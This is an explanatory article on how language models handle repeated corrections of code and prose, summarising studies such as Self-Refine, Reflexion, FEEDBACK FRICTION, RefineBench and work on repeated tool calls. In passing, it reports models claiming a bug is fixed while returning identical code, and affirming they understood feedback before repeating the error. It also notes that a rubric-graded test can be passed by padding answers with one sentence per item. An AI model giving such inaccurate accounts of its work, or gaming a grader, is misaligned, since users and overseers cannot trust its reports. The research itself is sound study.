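# How language models respond to correction: repeated feedback on code and writing

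## What happens when a user tells a model its answer is wrong

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as do coding agents, which write and edit software. Their first answer is often not good enough, so people say what is wrong and ask again. This cycle of answer, feedback and new answer is a critique loop. Every attempt after the first is a revision, and the person or model that writes the feedback is the critic.

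A feedback loop can include a person or run unattended, as when a coding agent executes its program, reads the error message and tries again. In either case, the revision can fix the answer, repeat the same error or break something that was correct.

### What the model reads

Telling a model that its answer is wrong does not change its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that hold what it has learned. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze the weights when they release a model, so telling it in a chat that it did a good job does not alter them either. Freezing protects the model, because if every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily corrupt it, and well-meaning ones would probably gradually undo its original training. Corrections can still influence a later version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When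 AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates the usual cycle with an imaginary coding assistant. People use the frozen model for months, and the developers then collect feedback, train a second version and release it.

A correction changes the transcript, which is everything the model can read when it writes its next answer: the task, its earlier answers and the feedback. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation, including Claude's earlier answers, with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement for the GPT models. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier text still goes into the model each time,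 and OpenAI bills for it as input.

When a user types "that's wrong", the program appends the faulty answer and the complaint to the original request and sends all of it to the model. The model then writes a new answer, token by token, based on all of this text. Only the complaint marks the earlier answer as wrong. Including the faulty answer helps the model work out what to change, but it can also make the model more likely to write the same thing again.

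The transcript has a maximum length, called the context window. In a long session, the harness (the software that controls what goes into the model's transcript and runs its tools) may cut or summarise older material, and an early correction can be lost in the process.

### What the feedback can contain

Take a request for a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from a to b inclusive, and returns 0 if a is larger than b. The model writes:

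```python
def sum_between(a, b):
    total = 0
    for i in range(a, b):
        total += i
    return total
```

Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the loop never adds `b`. Because of this off-by-one error, `sum_between(1, 4)` returns 6 instead of 10.

Binary feedback indicates only that the function is wrong. Diagnostic feedback shows what failed, for instance that the call with 1 and 4 returned 6 instead of 10. A written critique explains the cause and may also suggest a fix, such as extending the loop to b + 1 because it ends one number early. The user can also make a direct edit, adding the `+ 1` and returning the function for further work. In a chat window, the old version then stays in the transcript above the new one. A developer can remove the old version, because Anthropic's API accepts earlier "Claude" answers that Claude did not write.

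*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how models use reward signals, similarly distinguishes bare scores from written critiques. Scores are easy to feed into an algorithm but carry little detail. Wu also lists sources of automatic feedback: the model's criticism of its own work, other models, fixed rules, reference works, and tools such as compilers.

Detailed feedback helps much more on some tasks than on others. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had models criticise and revise their own output, and compared the results with specific comments, generic comments and none. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. When the task was to speed up Python programs, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

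### Five possible results

The best outcome is a fix. The model changes `range(a, b)` to `range(a, b + 1)` and leaves the rest alone.

The model may instead respond with exact repetition, returning the same five faulty lines word for word, perhaps with an apology and an assurance that the bug is gone. Madaan and colleagues observed this in Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, which sometimes repeated its output even when the researchers supplied the feedback themselves.

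A reworded answer with the same fault is harder to spot:

```python
def sum_between(a, b):
    return sum(range(a, b))
```

This version is shorter and looks like a fresh attempt. It still returns 6.

Then there is the fix that breaks something else:

```python
def sum_between(a, b):
    return (a + b) * (b - a + 1) // 2
```

The formula returns 10 for 1 and 4, which fixes the error the user reported. But `sum_between(5, 2)` now returns −7, where the faulty original correctly returned 0. This is a regression, a revision that breaks something that was right before. It came from regeneration, which means rewriting the whole answer when a local change would do. A user who tests only the example that failed will miss it.

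The last result occurs when the model's first answer is correct. Suppose the first version already had `b + 1`, and the user miscounts and reports an error, or just asks whether the model is sure. The model then removes the `+ 1`, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

The same five results occur in prose. Suppose a draft reads, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 as the entrance to a world's fair for the centenary of the French Revolution. Gustave Eiffel's company built it in a little over two years." The tower opened in 1889, so a fix changes only the year. Exact repetition returns the paragraph unchanged. A rewording might begin "As the century drew to a close, in 1899, Paris gained a new landmark", which has better rhythm but keeps the wrong year. A regression would correct the year but change the building time to twelve years. If the draft already had the correct year, the model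 may change it to 1899 when a user insists.

The error is easier to find in the function than in the paragraph, because a test exposes faulty code immediately and there is no equivalent test for prose. The only clue in the text is that the French Revolution began in 1789, which fits a centenary in 1889, and a reader has to make that connection unprompted.

Revising a text can make it worse. Madaan and colleagues describe a model that had to make an acronym out of a long title and score each attempt out of 25 for qualities such as spelling and ease of pronunciation. Its four attempts were USTACCSF (11), TACC-SIM (17), TACCSF (12) and TACC-SIMF (17), so most of the improvement from the first attempt to the second was lost in the third. The researchers addressed this by keeping the best-scoring attempt instead of the latest.

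Experiments often count results more coarsely than this. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorts answers into four groups: unchanged, right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to a different wrong answer. The "unchanged" group includes both right answers the model kept and wrong answers it repeated, which are very different outcomes for a user.

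### The dispute of 2023

Research on critique loops took its present shape in 2023. *Self-Refine*, published in March of that year, tested self-refinement: a critique loop in which the model criticises its own answer and gets no outside information. The procedure is simple enough to write in one line:

yₜ₊₁ = M(p ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ f₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fₜ)

Here M is the model, p the instruction to revise, x the task, each y a draft and each f the model's comments on that draft; ‖ means "followed by". Every draft and comment stays in the transcript, and Madaan and colleagues hoped this history would let the model avoid repeating its mistakes. They ran up to four rounds on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies 74.6% of the time and its first drafts 25.4% of the time. The share of programs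 that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%.

School mathematics was the exception. GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. Revision had little effect because ChatGPT found nothing wrong with its own solutions to 94% of the problems. Among 35 failed revisions examined in mathematics and code, the comments had misplaced the error in 33% and proposed the wrong fix in 61%, while only 6% failed because the model carried out good advice badly.

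*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model tests its code and, after a failed attempt, writes itself a short note on what went wrong to read before trying again. With GPT-4, this raised the share of solved problems on HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, from 80.1% to 91.0%. The model wrote its own tests, but an interpreter ran them, so each revision was based on how the code actually behaved. The quality of the tests mattered. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, the method did slightly worse than a single attempt, 77.1% against 80.1%. There, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

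In October 2023, Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct itself does not give the right answer at the first attempt. They suspected that earlier gains on reasoning tasks came from the way the experiments were set up. In several of them, a program compared each answer with the known solution and stopped asking for revisions once the two matched. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with this check and then without it, so that the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

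| Model and test | First answer | Loop with the label | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

When the model revises only the answers labelled wrong, it cannot change a right answer to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice question, the label also rules out one of the options. Without the label, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the mathematics problems, and when it did change an answer, it made right answers wrong more often than it corrected wrong ones.

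Some of the drop in accuracy probably came from the wording, since a prompt such as "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell only from 91.5% to 90.0%. But accuracy for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% with the same prompt, so wording cannot explain the whole drop. The samples were also small, with 200 questions per test for every model except GPT-3.5.

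Most of the apparent contradiction between these findings comes from differences in what new information the model had when revising. In *Reflexion*, it had the results of running its code. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests in an experiment on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, accuracy fell from 68% to 52%, below the 60% that GPT-4 reached in a single attempt. Without tests, the model couldn't tell when a program was already right, so it kept editing and made harmful edits. *Self-Refine* found almost no gain in mathematics when the model relied only on its own judgment, but with an added signal for wrong answers, GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1% to 68.9%.

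Feedback can also introduce new information by stating a requirement that the first prompt left unclear. In one *Self-Refine* task, ChatGPT had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, and the feedback loop raised its coverage of those words from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt didn't make clear that every word was required, while the feedback step identified the missing ones. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, a single attempt covered 81.8% of the words. Adding the feedback loop then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

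In tasks like the dialogue replies, the model improved its work without any outside facts. Huang and colleagues allow for such cases, noting that a model may be able to judge whether a reply is inappropriate even when it cannot find the error in its own reasoning. Ryo Kamoi of Penn State, who surveyed the conflicting studies with colleagues, made a similar point in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM. He said that a model has to detect an error before it can correct it, and that detection is the bottleneck.

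In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models review their answers without outside feedback. One task was to find values that make a logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, the same model corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. These results slightly qualify the 2023 conclusion, because they show that a revision can succeed without new information if the model can reliably check its own answer.

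A separate objection, which Stav and colleagues did not test, is that a feedback loop generates several answers, so it should be compared with generating several independent answers. When Huang and colleagues had copies of ChatGPT debate the mathematics problems, accuracy was 83.0% with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent answers. The two approaches have separate measures. Pass@K is the share of tasks solved at least once in K independent attempts without feedback, and Seq@K is the share solved within K attempts when feedback follows each failure.

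*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that almost every recent system for refining answers bases its critique on something external, such as running the code, looking up a source or calling a solver.

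## Ten attempts with near-perfect feedback

A revision can fail because the feedback was poor or because the model didn't use good feedback. The experiments of 2023 mostly didn't separate these causes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*. They showed the critic the right answer to make bad feedback rare, then counted the questions the model had not answered correctly after ten attempts. The model still had some wrong answers on almost every test, a shortfall they called feedback friction.

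### The experiment

One model, the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the critic receives the question, the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, if the test supplies one, a worked solution. The critic writes a comment on which step went wrong and how to reach the right answer, without revealing that answer. The solver then tries again, given the question, its failed answers and the comments on them. The process stops at the first right answer or after ten attempts. Because the solver never retries a question it got right, accuracy cannot fall from one attempt to the next.

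The feedback came in three grades. The lowest was binary feedback. In the middle grade, the solver wrote its own comment after seeing the correct answer, which is more help than self-refinement offers. In the highest grade, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the comments, and it did about as well as Claude 3.7 in the team's internal tests. Critics sometimes include the answer despite being told not to, so a filter replaced it with "[masked]". The filter hid the letter of the right option in multiple-choice questions and every accepted form of the answer in trivia questions.

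The solvers worked on nine tests:

- AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American school mathematics competition) and MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions with four options each
- MMLU and MMLU Pro, exam questions from many subjects, with four and up to ten options
- TriviaQA and PopQA, short factual questions
- multiplication of five-digit numbers, once in ordinary notation and once in base 16

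To save time, the team used only a tenth of the questions from MMLU, MMLU Pro and the two trivia sets. The solvers were three open models from Meta (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without "extended thinking", in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

### Target accuracy

A solver can fall short of 100% through no fault of its own, because the comment was wrong or because the question was ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare each solver with a target accuracy, meaning the score of an ideal model that acted on all the feedback it received. To get it, they sort the questions that stay unsolved by cause. In effect:

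target accuracy = 100% − share of all questions left unsolved for reasons other than resistance to feedback

Suppose a solver ends at 80%, and 30% of its remaining errors come from poor comments or ambiguous questions. Those errors make up 6% of the test, so the target is 94%, and the friction is the 14 points between 80 and 94. The target's reliability depends on sorting the errors correctly. If the sorter attributes an error to the solver when the critic caused it, the target and the apparent friction both rise.

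### What ten attempts achieved

Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and then the curves flattened. The best solvers ended 15 to 25 points below target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking started far ahead on AIME, at around 50% against 20 to 35% for the others, but it also levelled off below its target. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model got above 20% in base 16.

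Better feedback raised scores considerably. The team compared the three grades only on the Llama models because of the cost of running Claude. With comments from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick ended with 22 of the 30 AIME problems solved (73.3%), compared with 14 under binary feedback, a gain of 26.7 points. Llama 4 Scout gained ten problems and Llama 3.3 gained eight. On GPQA, the comments added 13.1 points for Scout, 6.6 for Llama 3.3 and 10.6 for Maverick, which reached 96.5%.

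The comments helped even on questions that a model rarely got right alone. In a side analysis, Llama 3.3 answered each question 100 times. On the 122 trivia questions that it got right at most one time in ten, its accuracy rose from 4.1% at the first attempt to 75.4% at the end of the loop. On 58 such questions in GPQA, it rose from 3.4% to 81.0%.

The models' failures with binary feedback on multiple-choice questions are harder to excuse. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that crossed out each letter after a failure would have the right one by its fourth attempt, without knowing any science. Maverick had ten attempts and still left about 14% of the questions unsolved. Jiang and colleagues had worried that solvers would work through the letters and make the test meaningless, but the models often stayed with one or two options that the transcript already marked as wrong. This result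 depends less than any other in the study on the quality of the comments or on anyone's judgment about the cause of an error.

### Sorting the errors that remained

To find out why questions stayed unsolved, the team had another OpenAI model, o4-mini, read the record of each failure by the two versions of Claude and assign a cause. Two people labelled random samples of 50 errors per task, and o4-mini agreed with them 96% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives the percentage of unsolved questions that o4-mini attributed to resistance and to poor feedback. The few others had different causes, such as an answer in the wrong format.

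| Test | Claude 3.7: resistance | Claude 3.7: poor feedback | With thinking: resistance | With thinking: poor feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 30.8 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 25.0 | 71.7 | 28.3 |
| GPQA | 100 | 0 | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The feedback was closest to perfect on AIME and GPQA, where the critic had a worked solution. On MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, it had only the final answer and had to guess at the reasoning, and a quarter or more of the remaining errors came from the critic's mistakes. The percentages for AIME and GPQA are based on very few questions. A gap of 15 to 25 points on AIME is five to eight problems, and 85.7% is six errors out of seven.

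In one example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout was asked for the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. The correct answer is 1/2. Scout treated the region around the centre as a smaller rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4. The critic explained that the region's boundaries are slanted, not parallel to the sides. When asked whether it had changed its view, Scout answered yes and correctly restated the point about slanted lines. Its next attempt described a small square and ended with 1/4 again.

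That pattern was general. When the team asked solvers whether they understood the feedback, over 95% of the replies were yes, and when it asked whether they had updated their view of the problem, over 96% were. A user learns almost nothing from such a reply about whether the next answer will be better.

### Forcing a different answer

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each token, made Scout's and Maverick's answers more varied but hardly changed their accuracy. In the main experiment, the Llama models ran at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable token. To keep Scout and Maverick from returning to the same answers, the team raised the temperature by 0.15 with each attempt, but most of the new answers were also wrong.

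Banning earlier answers worked better. At each attempt the solver wrote 25 answers, and a program discarded any that had already failed and picked at random from the rest. If none were left, it picked one of the 25 anyway. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, though still not to the target. The shortfall on GPQA is odd because each question has only four options, so trying a new one each round would cover them all by the fourth attempt. For a question to remain unsolved after ten attempts, all 25 samples must have given rejected letters (or no readable letter) round after round, even at high temperature.

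### Explanations that failed, and one that half survived

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the friction. One was that a model might be less likely to change its answers about the subjects it has read about most often. PopQA records Wikipedia page views for the subject of each question, which roughly indicate how much text about it a model has seen. Llama 3.3's accuracy, before or after feedback, showed no consistent relation to page views.

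Difficulty did not explain it either. Scout began at 2.2% on five-digit multiplication and 0.9% on six-digit multiplication, yet it improved more on the longer numbers. The models also did not all fail the same questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, all three failed only two. On AIME, all three failed five of 14.

The verdict on confidence depends on how one measures it. The average probability that a model gives to the tokens of its first answer predicted whether that answer was right, but it was a poor guide to whether feedback would help. The team then tried semantic entropy, which measures how far a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question many times. They drew 50 answers, grouped those that agreed, and computed

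H = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability of the group Cᵢ. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is about 0.69. When H was close to 0, feedback fixed almost none of the initial errors, while at high H it fixed 40 to 80% of them. The abstract of the preprint still lists overconfidence among the causes ruled out. In the abstract published by the NeurIPS conference, Jiang and colleagues say instead that confidence predicts resistance.

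This explains less than it seems to, though. The 50 answers came from a prompt that already contained the failed attempt and the feedback on it. If a model is told that its answer is wrong and then gives the same wrong answer 50 times, its entropy is zero, but this mostly restates that the model did not change its answer. The team concedes that it cannot explain the mechanism. Its tests also don't rule out a simpler possibility, that having the failed answers in the transcript makes the model more likely to copy them.

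### Resistance or inability

The conclusion that models resist feedback is somewhat too broad. The paper uses "resistance" for any failure to carry out clear and accurate advice, whether the model ignores the advice or tries to follow it and can't. Base-16 multiplication looks like the second kind of failure. For this task the filter left the partial products in the comment and hid only the final sum, so the solver only had to add a few numbers in base 16. Models that fail at this ten times are probably just bad at base-16 addition. Hiding the answer causes a similar problem with trivia. A model that has never learned a name can't produce it from hints about the period or the country, and a user who knew the name would normally just supply it.

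The sorting by o4-mini doesn't establish which kind each failure is. Its instructions included a category for problems beyond the solver's ability, but it put none of Claude's AIME failures there. Claude's target on AIME is therefore 100% under the formula above, and every AIME problem it could not solve in ten attempts counts as friction.

Sometimes the solver may have been right. One of the paper's examples of resistance is an MMLU question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, better known as the Green Revolution. Scout chose wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug. The critic, which had to follow the answer key, replied that a different cereal came first, and Scout chose wheat again. Most histories begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, so the key is probably wrong. Wrong keys can't explain most of the friction, though, because they would have made all the models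 get stuck on the same questions, and the models mostly didn't.

The size of the gap also reflects the models available in early 2025. Claude 3.7 came out that February, and newer models have since replaced all five solvers.

### RefineBench: telling the model what is missing

*RefineBench* (November 2025) seems to contradict all this. Lee, Kim and colleagues built it to test revision on the kind of open-ended request that people actually make. They found that about 10% of 159,134 ChatGPT queries asked for some form of refinement. The test has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from South Korean university exams and questions from the California bar exam. Mathematics makes up 32% of the problems. Each problem has a rubric with an average of 9.9 yes-or-no items. GPT-4.1 checks every answer against the rubric, and an answer passes only if it meets every item.

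The team ran 34 models for five turns in each of two settings. In self-refinement, the model could stop when it found nothing left to improve. In guided refinement, it received the items it had failed. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
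| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 | 10.7 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.3 | 5.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.5 | 4.7 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Self-refinement barely helped, consistent with the 2023 results. With guidance, most of the large commercial models came close to the maximum score, with GPT-5 the main exception. Claude 3.7 was tested both here and in the Johns Hopkins study by Jiang's team, so newer models don't explain the difference between the two studies' results. In the Johns Hopkins study, it still hadn't solved some AIME problems after ten attempts, while here it rose from 8.4% to 93.3% in five turns.

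Lee and colleagues gave a different kind of feedback. For most problems, they had language models write the rubric from a reference answer, then corrected it by hand. A model that fails an item therefore learns something that a good answer contains, and the team describes no filter to keep results out of the feedback. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, the solver learns where it went wrong but has to find the right answer itself. With Lee and colleagues' feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 failed only 16 of the 1,000 problems in the end, so even if all 16 were in mathematics, it passed about 95% of the mathematics problems. A model that gained two points on its own probably could not have done that unless the items revealed much of the solution.

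The rubric also provides both the feedback and the grade, so a model can pass by adding a sentence for each rubric item, whether or not the essay as a whole improves. Adding a missing point to an essay or legal analysis is also easier than dropping an answer and arguing for another, as a model must do after a wrong choice on GPQA.

Some friction remains in RefineBench. Llama 4 Scout and Maverick were told which items they had failed, but after five turns more than a third of their answers still missed at least one. The stronger models mostly lacked the ability to identify what needed fixing. When Lee and colleagues added the full rubric to the self-refinement prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% of the problems at the fifth turn instead of 31.3%, and Llama 3.1 70B passed 48.2% instead of 4.6%. In another run, they disclosed only half of the items, and the models addressed those accurately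 but made little progress on the others.

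## Why models repeat an attempt that has just failed

The solvers in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* often returned to answers that the transcript already marked as wrong, but the study did not determine whether having those answers in the transcript was part of the cause. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this in small models that write tool calls, which are lines of text such as `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` that the harness runs as commands.

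When a call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the transcript and ask the model to continue. In all six models that Gumaan tested, this record made the model more likely to write the same call again, although it should have the opposite effect. A follow-up study two months later found that the effect holds only for mistakes the model would not have made by itself, and reverses for mistakes it was already likely to make.

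### Corrective gain

The probability that a model writes a particular call is the product of the probabilities of the call's tokens, which for 20 tokens is usually tiny. The natural logarithm of this probability, called the log-probability, is easier to work with because it turns the product into a sum. It is measured in nats. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, one half has −0.69, and one in a million has −13.8. Each added nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72.

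Gumaan defines the corrective gain of a failure record as

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C + a + error)

where C is the transcript before the attempt, a is the call that fails, and P(a | C) is the probability that the model writes a when the transcript is C. If G is positive, the record made the failed call less likely. If G is negative, the record made it more likely.

The record adds both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To measure these separately, Gumaan swapped the error message for a neutral one, "Call recorded.", and computed the probability again. This gives two terms:

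copying term = log P(a | C + a + neutral message) − log P(a | C)

meaning term = log P(a | C + a + error) − log P(a | C + a + neutral message)

The copying term measures the effect of having the failed text in the transcript, and the meaning term measures the effect of marking it as failed. They add up to −G. A clearer error message can change only the meaning term.

The main tests used a simulated office with 12 tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. A program took working tool calls and broke each one in one of eight ways, such as dropping an argument or misspelling the tool's name. The models came from the SmolLM2, Qwen and Llama families and had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan computed how probable each broken call was before and after the failure, without having the models generate any text.

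### One call worked by hand

If a user asks for Dana Bergmann's email address, the correct call is `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`. The broken call, `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, fails because the tool has no `contact_name` argument. The broken call's log-probability before the attempt, −26, is made up, but the changes in the table are Gumaan's averages for SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model.

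| Added to the transcript | Log-probability of the broken call | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −26.00 | 5 in a trillion |
| The call and "Call recorded." | −4.31 | 1.3% |
| The call and the error message | −2.08 | 12.5% |

The copying term is −4.31 − (−26) = 21.69 nats, and the meaning term is −2.08 − (−4.31) = 2.23 nats, so the corrective gain is −23.92. The model had almost no chance of writing this call before it failed, and a one in eight chance afterwards. The error message made the problem slightly worse, possibly because explaining the error requires naming the tool and the argument again.

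The correct call also becomes more likely, since it shares most of its tokens with the broken one. In SmolLM2-135M, the correct call gained 11.34 nats on average, but the broken call gained 23.92, a net shift of 12.58 nats toward the broken call.

### Results for the six models

The corrective gain averaged −17.38 nats per call, or about −1.03 nats per token, which is a factor of 2.8 in probability for each token (Gumaan says odds, but strictly it is probability). For every model, the gain was negative on at least 90% of the items. The copying term accounted for 83% of the total.

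Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, the model never produced the failed call before the attempt. Afterwards, it repeated the call exactly on 19% of the items.

Almost all of that 19% comes from the SmolLM2 family. The rates were 43%, 41% and 27% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama, the failed call became about 250,000 times more probable on average, but it had been so improbable that greedy decoding still never chose it.

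A second set of tests used Python exercises from MBPP. A script made one small edit to a correct function, ran the exercise's tests and recorded Python's error output. The gain was again close to −1 nat per token in the three models tested. Here the meaning term had the intended sign, meaning the error output pushed the model away from the faulty function, but it was tiny. In SmolLM2-360M it was −0.67 nats. The copying term, which reflects the function's presence in the transcript, was 71.02 nats, about 100 times as large.

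Rewriting the error message as a bare category name or as a long message that named the correct argument did not measurably change the chance of a repeat. Extra copies of the failed call made a repeat more likely. The call's log-probability rose by a further 0.71 nats if the error message quoted it, and by 3.33 nats if the same call failed twice. When the transcript instead recorded a different failed call, the original call's log-probability was 13.71 nats lower, even though the two calls shared most of their tokens.

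### How copying works

These models are transformers, a type of network whose attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the prediction of the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. For example, if the text contains A followed by B, and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes B more likely.

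This is a problem for revisions, as in the function that adds up the numbers from a to b. The faulty version contains `range(a, b)`, and the fix is `range(a, b + 1)`. When the model has written `range(a, b` in its new version, an induction head can match those tokens to the failed answer and make the closing bracket that followed them there more likely. A good local fix keeps most of the old text, so the new version matches the failed answer for a long stretch just before the place where they should differ.

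Repeating text also makes a model more likely to repeat it again. In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raises the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that sentences that were more probable to begin with became more likely to recur. An agent that has failed three times with the same call has three copies of it in the transcript, which may make a fourth attempt more likely.

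Models can copy meaning as well as exact wording. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025) found attention heads that copy whole words by meaning, separate from the heads that copy token by token. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. This could help explain why a model sometimes rewords an answer but keeps its fault, although the study covered words and short texts, not errors in code.

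Gumaan didn't examine the heads inside the six models, so the link from induction heads to repeated calls is an inference.

### Why "do not repeat X" does so little

A prohibition usually has to name what it forbids, and *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes how mentioning a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even if the prompt forbids it.

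*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B uses a word it has been told not to use. The model had to complete 2,500 prompts, such as one about the capital of France, without using the expected word. It broke the ban in 5% of answers when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. In 27% of the failures, the ban raised the probability of the forbidden word. More often it lowered the probability, but not by enough. For the most likely words, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 when it worked and 0.19 when it failed.

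Gumaan's instruction was "Do not repeat a call that has already failed", followed by advice to change the call. This changed the log-probability of a repeat by 0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. The instruction never quotes the call, so it adds no new copy of it to the transcript. The result therefore fits Rana's more common failure, a ban that is too weak, better than the pink elephant effect Gumaan cites. A user who writes "stop using `range(a, b)`" adds another copy of the call to the transcript, and the test with quoted calls suggests that this makes a small model slightly more likely to write it again.

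### Four remedies

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. The standard harness kept each failed call and its error message. The alternatives were:

- a written prohibition, added to the standard transcript
- a description in place of the failed call, for instance that an attempt with `find_contact` failed because an argument name was not recognised
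- a block on failed calls, in which the harness sets the probability of the last token that would complete one to zero
- deletion of the failed attempt, so that the model tries again from the transcript it had before

The block applies only to the last token because the correct call often starts the same way as the failed one. In the table, "repeats" is the percentage of failed calls that exactly matched an earlier failure, and "loops" is the percentage of tasks that ran out of steps with a repeated call.

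| Harness | Tasks solved, of 24 | Repeats | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 31 | 29 |
| Prohibition | 14 | 24 | 17 |
| Description | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Block | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Description and block | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Deletion | 8 | 80 | 67 |

The description looked best in the probability tests, where it removed 76% of the unwanted effect. A bare note that the attempt failed did about as well in those tests, so the benefit came from leaving out the failed call, not from the explanation. In free use, the description and the block both reduced repetition, but neither helped the model solve more tasks.

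In one task, the model had to save a converted distance to a file and wrote `write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`, which the harness rejected. Under the standard harness, it wrote this call five times. With the block in place, it kept the call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. With the description, it wrote the original call five times again, although the transcript no longer contained it. The request and the list of tools that had led the model to the wrong call were still there and could lead it to the same call again.

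Oddly, the model solved four more tasks with the prohibition, even though it didn't clearly repeat itself less. Gumaan offers no explanation, and the result may not hold elsewhere because the test used only one very small model and 24 tasks.

Deleting the failed attempt from the transcript did worst because greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same transcript, so the model was certain to repeat the failure. Most chat assistants sample with some randomness, so this result is weak evidence for or against starting a new chat.

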